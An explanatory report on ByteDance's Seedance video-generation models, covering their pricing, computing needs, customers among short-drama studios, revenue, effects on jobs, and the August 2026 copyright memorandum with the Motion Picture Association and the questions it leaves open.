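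In China, Volcano Engine dropped its 10-million-yuan minimum for basic access in April, but it still required an annual contract of at least that size for the full version, which could handle many requests at once and make videos of real people who had given permission. Cheng's *How Seedance put ByteDance back in the AI race* describes these terms and puts the model's price at nearly double that of other Chinese video models. Kling responded with discounts of 20% to 30%.

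Consumers pay through subscriptions and credits in apps such as Dreamina, so their cost per clip depends on the plan.

### The cost of a 90-second episode

At $0.30 per second, a 15-second clip costs $4.50. A 90-second episode made from six of these clips would cost $27 if the studio could use every clip it generated, but $81 if it kept only one in three and had to generate 18.

Filming a short drama costs about ten times as much as making it with AI, according to an estimate by Wang Xiaoshu, founder of the short drama distributor Jiashu Technology. Leaving out the most expensive productions, Wang estimated that a 100-minute drama costs 500,000 to 1 million yuan to film and 50,000 to 100,000 yuan to make with AI. For 90 seconds, that is about $1,100 to $2,200 for filming and $110 to $220 for AI.

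The $81 covers only generating the clips, not the script, the reference pictures, the editing or the staff who write prompts and choose clips. The model's price includes speech, but a studio that wants a character to keep the same voice all season may also have to pay an actor. These costs would explain why Wang's AI estimate is higher than $81, even though Chinese studios pay about half as much per second.

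Wang's figures imply a saving of about 90%. According to CnTechPost, Volcano Engine advertises savings of 70% to 90%, based on reports from film and short drama producers. Wang distributes AI dramas and Volcano Engine sells the model, so both have an interest in a high figure.

The saving depends heavily on how many clips the studio throws away. The makers of *Hell Grind*, an AI feature film, generated more than 16,000 clips for its first 22 minutes and kept 253 shots, according to *Seedance 2.5来了，但行业真的准备好了吗？* (2026), an August article on the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体. That is about 63 clips per shot. If the clips averaged five seconds and cost $0.30 per second, 90 seconds of the film would cost about $1,600 to generate, as much as filming a cheap drama. The film-makers may have used other generators at other prices, but anyone who rejects clips at that rate could lose most of the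 saving.

### Why video needs so much computing

fal publishes the formula for the number of tokens in a clip:

$$\text{tokens}=\frac{\text{height}\times\text{width}\times\text{seconds}\times 24}{1024}$$

In the formula, 24 is the number of frames per second, and 1,024 is 16 × 16 × 4, the size of the blocks that Seedance 1.0 compressed. Each billed token therefore probably stands for one block that the network processes. The formula gives 324,000 tokens for a 15-second clip of 1,280 by 720 pixels. ByteDance's slightly lower figure fits a frame of 1,248 by 704 pixels.

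A page of English text has roughly 700 tokens, so the clip has as many tokens as a document of about 460 pages. The gap in processing is wider still, because a language model mostly processes just the new token each time it writes one, while a diffusion model processes the whole clip at every step of noise removal. ByteDance hasn't published how many steps Seedance 2.0 takes, but with ten it would process 3.24 million tokens for one clip, about 4,600 times as many as a language model of the same size would for a page.

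Doubling the length of a clip doubles the tokens and the price, but it quadruples the comparisons needed for attention if the network compares every token with every other. This extra computation is one reason developers limit the length of clips.

Seedance 2.0 is probably also a very large model. Before training began, some members of the team wanted about 100 billion parameters, while Zeng Yan, who leads the project, wanted at least 200 billion. ByteDance's managers backed her, according to Cheng's unnamed sources. If the sources are right, the figure of 4.5 billion parameters in Scenario's guide is far too low.

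### Queues and chips

Cheng reports that people waited up to ten hours for a clip of 12 to 15 seconds during the Chinese New Year holiday. 钛媒体's *Seedance 2.5，要给机器人打工了* (2026) also describes daily queues of more than ten hours in the week after the launch. Dreamina began giving priority to users who subscribed and bought credits, and users who paid to shorten their wait provided some of the model's first income.

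ByteDance had fewer and less advanced AI chips than OpenAI or Google, according to Cheng. Within the company, Seedance ranked behind the language models and trained on weaker chips.

Running the finished model depends less on the best chips. A language model has to read its parameters from the chip's memory to write each new token, so memory speed often limits how fast it runs. A video model can use each parameter on thousands of tokens at once, so its speed depends more on how fast the chip calculates. One entrepreneur told Cheng's sources at the Chinese business outlet 36Kr that cheaper Chinese chips could therefore run video models.

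Tan Dai, the president of Volcano Engine, made a similar argument in June. He said that his company ran video on lower-end chips, so video and coding did not compete for computing power. He may be right that the two businesses need different chips, but ByteDance evidently wanted many more chips. 第一财经's *火山引擎谭待：Seedance2.0收入没有传言那么高* (2026), which reports Tan's remarks, also mentions that ByteDance was discussing buying at least 50,000 AI chips from the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX, mainly for running models.

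### Who uses the model

The best-documented customers are Chinese studios that make short dramas, which are serials watched on phones in episodes of a minute or two. COL Group and other leading producers signed up, and some customers paid 50 million yuan at once. On one platform that offers several video models, Seedance 2.0 received nearly 70% of requests. One leading drama company said it used the model for 90% of its production.

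Chinese media estimates of Seedance's use among short drama makers run as high as 95%, according to 钛媒体's *别再管豆包收费了，Seedance正在疯狂吸金*. None of these estimates comes from a published survey, but they all suggest that the model quickly became the standard tool.

ByteDance also encouraged the change through Hongguo, its short drama app, which pays studios a share of revenue adjusted by a multiplier. The head of one AI drama company said the multiplier was 60 to 80 for realistic AI dramas and 40 for ordinary filmed ones, although filmed dramas still had a higher base rate. The higher multiplier gave studios a reason to use AI beyond its quality and low production costs, and some of the money ByteDance paid them came back to it through Volcano Engine.

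ByteDance's competitor Tencent is among Seedance's top three customers in China, and another competitor, the video site Bilibili, is in the top ten, according to TechNode's *Overseas markets reportedly account for half of Seedance revenue* (2026). Both companies also publish games, but the rankings don't show whether their game developers use the model. ByteDance's team simulated or recorded games to produce training footage for the model, according to an employee quoted by Cheng.

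Advertisers can use Kickart, a ByteDance tool built on Seedance. A user can upload ten products and ten reference videos, and Kickart combines each product with each video to make 100 advertisements. The skincare brand Meifubao is a customer. Advertising suits the model well because the clips are short and advertisers can discard the bad ones.

According to 凤凰网, more than a quarter of Seedance's Chinese customers come from outside the internet industry, including manufacturers, retailers, schools and energy companies. Their share of spending could be much smaller.

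Robotics companies want to use the model to generate training footage, which is slow and expensive to film with real robots. *字节跳动发布Seedance 2.5，单次生成翻倍至30秒，AIGC落地加速* (张) describes several partners that ByteDance announced in July alongside the successor, Seedance 2.5. Noematrix generates examples of robots handling objects, adapted to different types of robot. Another company simulates flying robots avoiding obstacles and navigating indoors. The machinery maker XCMG uses Seedance for workers' training videos, and the carmaker XPeng uses it in product design.

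Some robotics companies were already using Seedance in June, before 2.5 came out, according to Tan. It is unclear how much the footage helps robots learn. A robot trained on a clip in which a cup slides slightly wrongly across a table may drop real cups, even if the error is minor enough for a film. Seedance 2.0 scored poorly on everyday physical reactions in ByteDance's image-to-video test, and the company acknowledged that 2.5 still had trouble with complex motion. A convincing test would compare how two robots handle real objects, one trained with the generated footage and the other without it.

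### A film in Hangzhou

Cao Yun works for a company in Hangzhou that makes animated short dramas. Her boss wanted an AI film good enough for cinemas, with an original script, a semi-realistic 3D look and 4K resolution. The company put almost all its resources into the project for half a year. By August, it had about 20 minutes of film and was struggling to get further.

Cao told 钛媒体 that the model could make a good shot but could not reliably match it to the dozens of shots around it. Fast cuts hide such mistakes in a short drama, but a cinema audience has time to notice when a coat or a room changes. The team repaired some shots with hand-built 3D models and ordinary editing.

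Testing at low resolution saved less money than the team had hoped. When Cao's colleagues reran a successful prompt at 1080p or 4K, they could get a noticeably different clip. They then had to pay for more attempts at the higher price.

At first, the company put few limits on computing power. As costs rose, it gave each employee a quota, counted wasted clips against their performance, and lowered the film's resolution to 1080p. Staff tried Seedance 2.5 but went back to 2.0. The older model filled in the gaps in a vague prompt, while 2.5 followed instructions more literally and needed precise descriptions of the camera and lighting. 钛媒体 doesn't report the budget or the size of the crew, so the film's cost per minute is unknown.

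Much smaller teams have had hits with AI, at least one of them without the best generator. Three people used a more basic tool called LibTV to make most of the early episodes of *被裁掉的女孩* ("The Girl Who Was Laid Off"), which had more than 300 million plays on Douyin. They switched to Seedance 2.5 for the second season, and viewers complained about a weaker story and more visible signs of AI. The new model was probably not the main cause, because the team had to work faster after its success and had less time for the script.

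### Was Seedance ByteDance's first profitable AI business?

By June, rumours were circulating in China that Seedance was the first ByteDance AI business to make significant money. Reports put its revenue at more than 1 billion yuan a month, or $2 billion a year. At about 1 yuan per second of video, 1 billion yuan a month would pay for nearly 32 years of footage.

Tan said on 23 June that all the circulating revenue figures were too high, and joked that the finance department kept asking him whether he was hiding money. He did not say that Seedance loses money.

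Other evidence suggests the revenue was still large. Tan told 36Kr that more than half of Volcano Engine's revenue from selling access to AI models in 2026 had come from Seedance. The company's sales target for that business was 15 billion yuan. If it meets the target and Seedance's share stays just above half, Seedance will bring in an average of at least 625 million yuan a month. Revenue was growing during the year, so that average could be consistent with both Tan's denial in June and a monthly figure above 1 billion yuan later.

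Consumer subscriptions may add to that. A strategist at a large company estimated Dreamina's revenue at 140 million yuan in March and 210 to 220 million in April, mostly from Seedance 2.0.

Reports on profit conflict. The Chinese outlet LatePost reported a gross margin of 70%, and several people in the industry estimated 90%. Tan told 36Kr that the margin was not that high. In August, TMTPost reported that Tan considered the model underpriced, and the outlet doubted that the price covered the cost of computing. An executive at Coze, ByteDance's platform for building AI agents, said that selling basic models alone made no money.

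The evidence suggests that Seedance brought in a lot of money, but even a 70% gross margin would not prove that it was profitable. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, mainly computing, and it normally leaves out the cost of developing the model. Cheng reports that more than 1,000 people evaluated data for Seedance and that ByteDance bought large quantities of film and television material to train it. Her sources don't name the films or say whether the purchases included the right to train on them, which would matter to the Hollywood studios.

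### Jobs

The clearest sign of lost work comes from China, where, according to Cheng's July report, short drama companies had stopped most of their live-action projects and moved to AI. Each cancelled shoot means less work for actors, camera crews, make-up artists and drivers, but the report gives no figure for jobs lost.

One person in the industry estimated that studios received about 1 billion yuan a month in shared revenue from filmed dramas in 2025, and that AI dramas were bringing in at least 300 million yuan a month after two or three months of rapid growth. Without a 2026 figure for filmed dramas, it is hard to tell how much of the AI revenue was new rather than diverted from them, or how much filmed work disappeared.

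Some of the savings on production went to advertising. Wang's company raised its daily spending on promoting AI dramas from a few hundred thousand yuan at the start of the year to several million. That money goes to platforms such as Douyin and Kuaishou rather than to film crews.

AI production has also created jobs, though some are insecure. A small contractor in Zhengzhou laid off nearly ten people in a week while still hiring others, according to an employee called Xiao Yu. The company works at the bottom of a chain of subcontractors and earns about 500 yuan per finished minute, but clients expect the quality that used to cost 1,000 yuan or more. It uses Seedance 2.5 for the shots that win contracts, then switches to 2.0 or something cheaper.

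The contractor's 500 yuan fee leaves little room for discarded clips. Volcano Engine charges about 57 yuan for one minute of Seedance 2.0 video, so if the contractor kept only one clip in nine, generating the video would use up the whole fee and leave nothing to pay people.

The better jobs seem to go to people who already had relevant skills. The creator of *归墟* ("Guixu"), another hit AI drama, made it alone after more than ten years in game art, product advertising and other visual work. Many of the other new jobs are on ByteDance's data team. The reseller Higgsfield has only about 150 employees, according to 钛媒体's *字节 Seedance 爆火背后，藏着一只 50 亿美元的独角兽*.

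No figures appear to exist for US jobs lost or created because of Seedance. The warnings from Rhett Reese and others in February were predictions, made before most Americans could use the model. Hollywood employment also depends on studio mergers, streaming budgets and how many productions move abroad, so a fall since April would not by itself show that Seedance was the cause. Effects companies' contracts would be better evidence, especially if they showed that a studio had cancelled specific shots and generated them instead.

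## The August 2026 agreement with the Motion Picture Association

Seedance 2.5 had already succeeded Seedance 2.0 when ByteDance and the MPA signed their agreement on 17 August 2026. The announcement cited the newer model as evidence that copyright protections had improved since the studios complained in February.

### Seedance 2.5

ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5 on 31 July. It makes clips of up to 30 seconds, which users can extend several times into a video a few minutes long. In one of ByteDance Seed's examples, the camera follows a singer in a single take from her dressing room, along a corridor and on to the stage of a packed arena. In another, the user supplies a clip set on a subway train and asks for 30 more seconds, in which a boy with a football runs out at the next stop and a man chases him through the streets.

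A user can supply up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips. The launch report by 张 describes two new kinds of reference. A film-maker can arrange a scene with 3D models without colour or texture, and Seedance adds the surfaces and lighting while keeping the positions and camera angles. The film-maker can also upload green-screen footage of a performer, and Seedance adjusts the lighting, the performer's walk and the movement of their clothes to suit a new setting.

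To edit a clip, the user picks a moment and describes what should change there, such as a character, a movement or a sound. The older model, Seedance 2.0, did not support editing the sound of an existing video, according to ByteDance's technical report.

In China, ByteDance put the model in Jimeng, Doubao and its agent platform Coze, and offered it to businesses through Volcano Engine. The BytePlus API was to follow. CapCut planned to start offering the model to subscribers abroad within a week, except in the United States.

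When the two sides signed, Business Standard reported that ByteDance said its newer models had stronger copyright protections. ByteDance did not explain what had changed. In its July launch post, CapCut listed much the same safeguards as it had in March.

The new features also make filtering harder. For each clip, ByteDance has to check up to 50 uploaded files, up from 15, and twice as much finished video. A plain 3D model could have Batman's outline without the colours or costume details that a filter might look for. ByteDance would then have to catch the character in the finished clip.

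### The memorandum of understanding

The agreement is a memorandum of understanding, a document that records what the parties intend to do. Whether a memorandum is a binding contract depends on its wording. ByteDance and the MPA announced theirs without releasing the text, so outsiders can't tell whether it is binding.

Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026) appears to reproduce most of the announcement. It describes "a shared framework to maintain strong guardrails" on video and image models "like Seedance and Seedream". It names the services TikTok, the TikTok USDS Joint Venture, CapCut and Dreamina, "among others".

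ByteDance has only a minority stake in the TikTok USDS Joint Venture, which runs TikTok's American business. The announcement names ByteDance and the MPA as parties, but not the joint venture. ByteDance could still require the joint venture to use the filters as a condition of supplying the models.

The announcement does not name BytePlus or Volcano Engine, though "among others" may include them. The omission matters because many people use Seedance through resellers such as fal and Higgsfield. A filter on ByteDance's servers could cover those customers, but one built into CapCut would not.

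ByteDance's main public commitment is to maintain the safeguards. Both sides also promised to keep working together to protect creative content worldwide. The MPA has not publicly withdrawn its February letter or promised that its members won't sue.

In a February statement from the Motion Picture Association (2026), its chairman, Charles Rivkin, demanded that ByteDance "immediately cease its infringing activity". In August, he called copyright "a cornerstone of the film and television industry" and said that several months of "constructive engagement" had produced "meaningful guardrails". He said both sides were determined to strengthen them.

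John Rogovin, ByteDance's general counsel and a former Warner lawyer, said the company respected intellectual property and that responsible innovation in AI "goes hand in hand" with protecting rights holders. He called the memorandum a framework for working together as the technology changes. Neither man mentioned training data in his statement.

The talks began shortly after the MPA's February letter, which covered the image model Seedream 5.0 Lite as well as Seedance 2.0. If they continued without a break, the MPA was negotiating with ByteDance when CapCut released Seedance 2.0 to Americans in April. The MPA said the memorandum formalised "meaningful progress in recent months", according to PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026). ByteDance therefore probably introduced many of the safeguards before signing.

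### What the public terms leave open

Neither side gave specifics about the safeguards, according to TheWrap's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok*. The public doesn't know which characters the filters cover, how often they may fail, or whether anyone outside ByteDance will check them.

A useful measure would be the share of infringing requests that succeed in a fixed test. If the MPA tried 1,000 varied prompts for protected characters and none worked, it could be fairly confident that fewer than 0.3% of similar requests would succeed.

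The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood’s MPA* argues that because the details are secret, ByteDance could easily loosen the safeguards without anyone noticing. The big studios are at less risk because they can subscribe to CapCut and test their own characters every week.

The announcement says Seedance 2.5 and Seedream 5.0 Pro have better protection, but doesn't say whether ByteDance made the same improvements to Seedance 2.0, which customers were still using. Filters on prompts, uploads and finished clips can work separately from the video model, so ByteDance could add them to 2.0 without retraining it.

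The public terms include no penalties. If the memorandum isn't binding and ByteDance doesn't meet those terms, the studios' main options would be to complain publicly again or sue over the infringing clips.

#### Payment, licences and training

The announcement describes only safeguards. It doesn't mention training or permission to use films, so there is no public basis for thinking that CapCut users may now make a Darth Vader film or that ByteDance pays Disney. Some coverage still makes the deal sound like a licence. TheWrap describes a framework for how the models "can pull from existing film and TV properties". The Chinese technology site IT168 wrote that the two sides would address infringement in training and offer a clearer path to licensed use, although it noted that the scope of any licence was still unclear.

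The Next Web points out that the agreement mostly addresses the studios' complaint about Seedance's clips, not the one about its training. A filter can stop users from generating a clip of Iron Man, but the model still contains whatever it learned about him. To remove that reliably, ByteDance would probably have to retrain the model without the studios' material.

In February, Disney accused ByteDance of a "virtual smash-and-grab" of its intellectual property, according to ArcaMax. If the accusation is true, better filters don't compensate Disney for the material ByteDance already took. Legal settlements usually cover past conduct. In 2025, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle authors' claims over pirated books. ByteDance and the MPA have not announced a similar payment.

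#### The studios' own claims

The MPA doesn't own its members' films, and in the United States only the owner of a right under copyright can normally sue for its infringement. Disney could therefore still have a claim against ByteDance unless it gave up that claim itself or authorised the MPA to do so. Rogovin thanked the MPA's members, which suggests that they took part in the talks, but they may not have signed anything.

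American law generally allows three years to bring a copyright claim, so the studios could wait until early 2029 to sue over the first Seedance 2.0 clips and watch how well the safeguards work in the meantime. This gives ByteDance a reason to keep its promises even if the memorandum has no penalties.

#### Actors and other rights holders

A photo caption in World IP Review's *Hollywood studios group signs AI deal with ByteDance* links the agreement to the clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt. But the announcement refers to "intellectual property" in general and doesn't mention faces or voices. Lawyers sometimes count likeness as intellectual property, so the agreement's unpublished text may cover it. Even so, the MPA couldn't give permission on behalf of Cruise or Pitt.

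CapCut separately forbids the unauthorised use of anyone's likeness. ByteDance's own rules therefore give actors some protection, but the company can change those rules without asking actors or their union.

Rights holders outside the MPA, including independent film-makers, illustrators, game companies and most Japanese anime studios, have no public role in the agreement. A filter built for Hollywood could help them if ByteDance adds their characters, but the announcement doesn't mention a way for them to request this.

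The agreement also doesn't include the YouTube creators who are suing ByteDance over AI training on behalf of themselves and others. ByteDance filed its *Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' First Amended Complaint* (2026) in that case ten days after it signed the memorandum and promised Hollywood further cooperation.

### How it compares with other approaches

Before 2026, the MPA mostly supported its members by issuing statements. The MPA's *Defending Creators* lists statements on the lawsuits against Midjourney and MiniMax and on the release of OpenAI's Sora 2. The MPA sent ByteDance its own letter and then negotiated with the company.

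Individual studios had already sent cease-and-desist letters, filed lawsuits and signed licences. Disney had done all three by February, as TheWrap reported in *Disney Hits ByteDance With Cease-and-Desist*. Lionsgate, which is not an MPA member, agreed in 2024 to let Runway train a custom model on its films.

| Approach | Example | What the studio or studios got | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|
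| Legal letter | Disney and Character.AI, 2025 | Character.AI changed how it used Disney's characters | No ruling on whether its earlier conduct was legal |
| Licence for characters | Disney and OpenAI, 2025 | A say over which characters Sora users could generate | Ended when OpenAI closed Sora |
| Licence for training | Lionsgate and Runway, 2024 | A custom model for its own productions | Covers only Lionsgate's library |
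| Lawsuit in progress | Disney, Universal and Warner against Midjourney | Access to training data under a court-approved procedure | Whether the training was fair use |
| Lawsuit against a foreign company | Disney, Universal and Warner against MiniMax | A ruling that the case can go ahead in the United States | Whether MiniMax infringed, and how to collect damages |
| Memorandum | MPA and ByteDance, 2026 | A promise to maintain safeguards on several services | Training, payment and past claims |

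The memorandum was quicker than going to court, as the MPA reached it just under six months after sending its letter. By comparison, fifteen months after Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, the two sides were still arranging access to the training data. The memorandum also applies worldwide, while a US judgment would mainly cover infringement in the United States.

A lawsuit, however, can force a company to hand over evidence, and a judge can punish it for disobeying an order. A licence can bring in money and set out exactly what users may do. Even Disney's more detailed licence to OpenAI, which covered more than 200 characters, excluded actors' faces and voices, leaving those to the performers.

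The Next Web thought the studios had negotiated partly because they might not win against a company that American courts can't easily reach. The MiniMax case makes that explanation less convincing. A federal court refused to dismiss it, according to Loeb & Loeb's June case summary, *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026). The judge found that the court had authority over the defendants, based in Shanghai and Singapore, and that the studios had plausibly alleged infringement both in training and in clips with "near perfect likenesses" of their characters.

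The ruling probably strengthened the studios' position in the talks, though it doesn't mean that MiniMax infringed. ByteDance has a larger American business than MiniMax, and it could see before it signed that being based in China might not keep it out of an American court.

### Reactions

The legal and trade press mostly welcomed the agreement or treated it as a change of direction. World IP Review called it "first-of-its-kind". Chen (2026), in *ByteDance and Hollywood reach copyright pact for AI video and image tools*, described a shift from confrontation to cooperation, and eWeek's *ByteDance, MPA Reach AI Copyright Agreement After Seedance Backlash* (2026) called it an "unlikely AI truce". The agreement was the first deal between Hollywood's trade body and an AI developer over safeguards. Disney's earlier deal with OpenAI covered only one studio.

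The Next Web considered the agreement a notable win for an industry that had struggled to impose terms on AI companies, and expected the MPA to cite it as an example to ByteDance's rivals. Midjourney is an obvious candidate, since it has argued that it can't actively police its tens of millions of users and relies on notices from copyright owners, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*. The studios can now reply that ByteDance has agreed to maintain filters on apps with far more users, though this argument would be stronger if they could show that the filters work.

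Warner made the best argument against the deal in its February letter, months before ByteDance signed. According to The Decoder, Warner described a familiar pattern in which AI companies first infringe copyright for marketing purposes and then add safeguards once legal pressure builds. ByteDance's actions in 2026 fit that pattern fairly well. Clips of famous characters made Seedance 2.0 known around the world, and the company then sold it abroad for months before reaching an agreement without any announced payment. Another developer could conclude that it is better off launching before it negotiates.

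But the dispute did hurt ByteDance. The company delayed the foreign launch, kept its API from American businesses and spent months building filters that also turn away paying customers. It is hard to tell whether this harm outweighed the benefit of the publicity.

The Next Web also called filters the "easy part" of the problem, though it described enforcement across ByteDance's apps as "a formidable undertaking". Filters are easier than retraining a model or settling what counts as fair use, but blocking nearly all copies of thousands of characters without refusing many legitimate requests is still difficult.

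SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union that condemned Seedance 2.0 in February, does not appear to have commented publicly on the memorandum. That doesn't necessarily mean it approves, since the announcement addressed the studios' complaint about copied characters far more directly than the union's complaint about faces and voices.

### From August to December

No studio appears to have sued ByteDance over Seedance since the agreement, and no major new complaint from the MPA has become public. This is only weak evidence that the safeguards work, because the two sides can now settle problems in private. Neither side has published test results. The best outside evidence is the research that Deadline reported in August, in which Seedance 2.5 blocked attempts to copy Hollywood's characters.

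In October, a federal judge in San Francisco let the YouTube creators' case over training go ahead, MediaPost reported. The memorandum doesn't protect ByteDance in that case because the creators aren't members of the MPA.

ByteDance also moved further into professional film-making. In August, it was testing Seedance Studio, a platform for planning, revising and finishing films, according to 钛媒体. In October, it offered the 4K version of Seedance 2.5 to 20 studios and directors around the world. About 20 other works were already in trials, and a satellite television channel planned to show one of them as early as November, according to EconoTimes. EconoTimes didn't name the studios, so it is unclear whether they included any MPA members.

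Volcano Engine says the 4K version better preserves colours, fine detail and small text from reference files. This helps a studio that uploads its own designs, but it would also help someone who gets another studio's film past the filter.

The MPA does not appear to have announced a similar agreement with another AI company by early December.

The film-maker Junie Lau says Seedance 3.0 will arrive in late December. It would be ByteDance's first new generation of the model since the agreement. In February, Warner asked why ByteDance had not added safeguards to Seedance 2.0 before releasing it. The studios will be able to check whether 3.0 has them on the day it is released.
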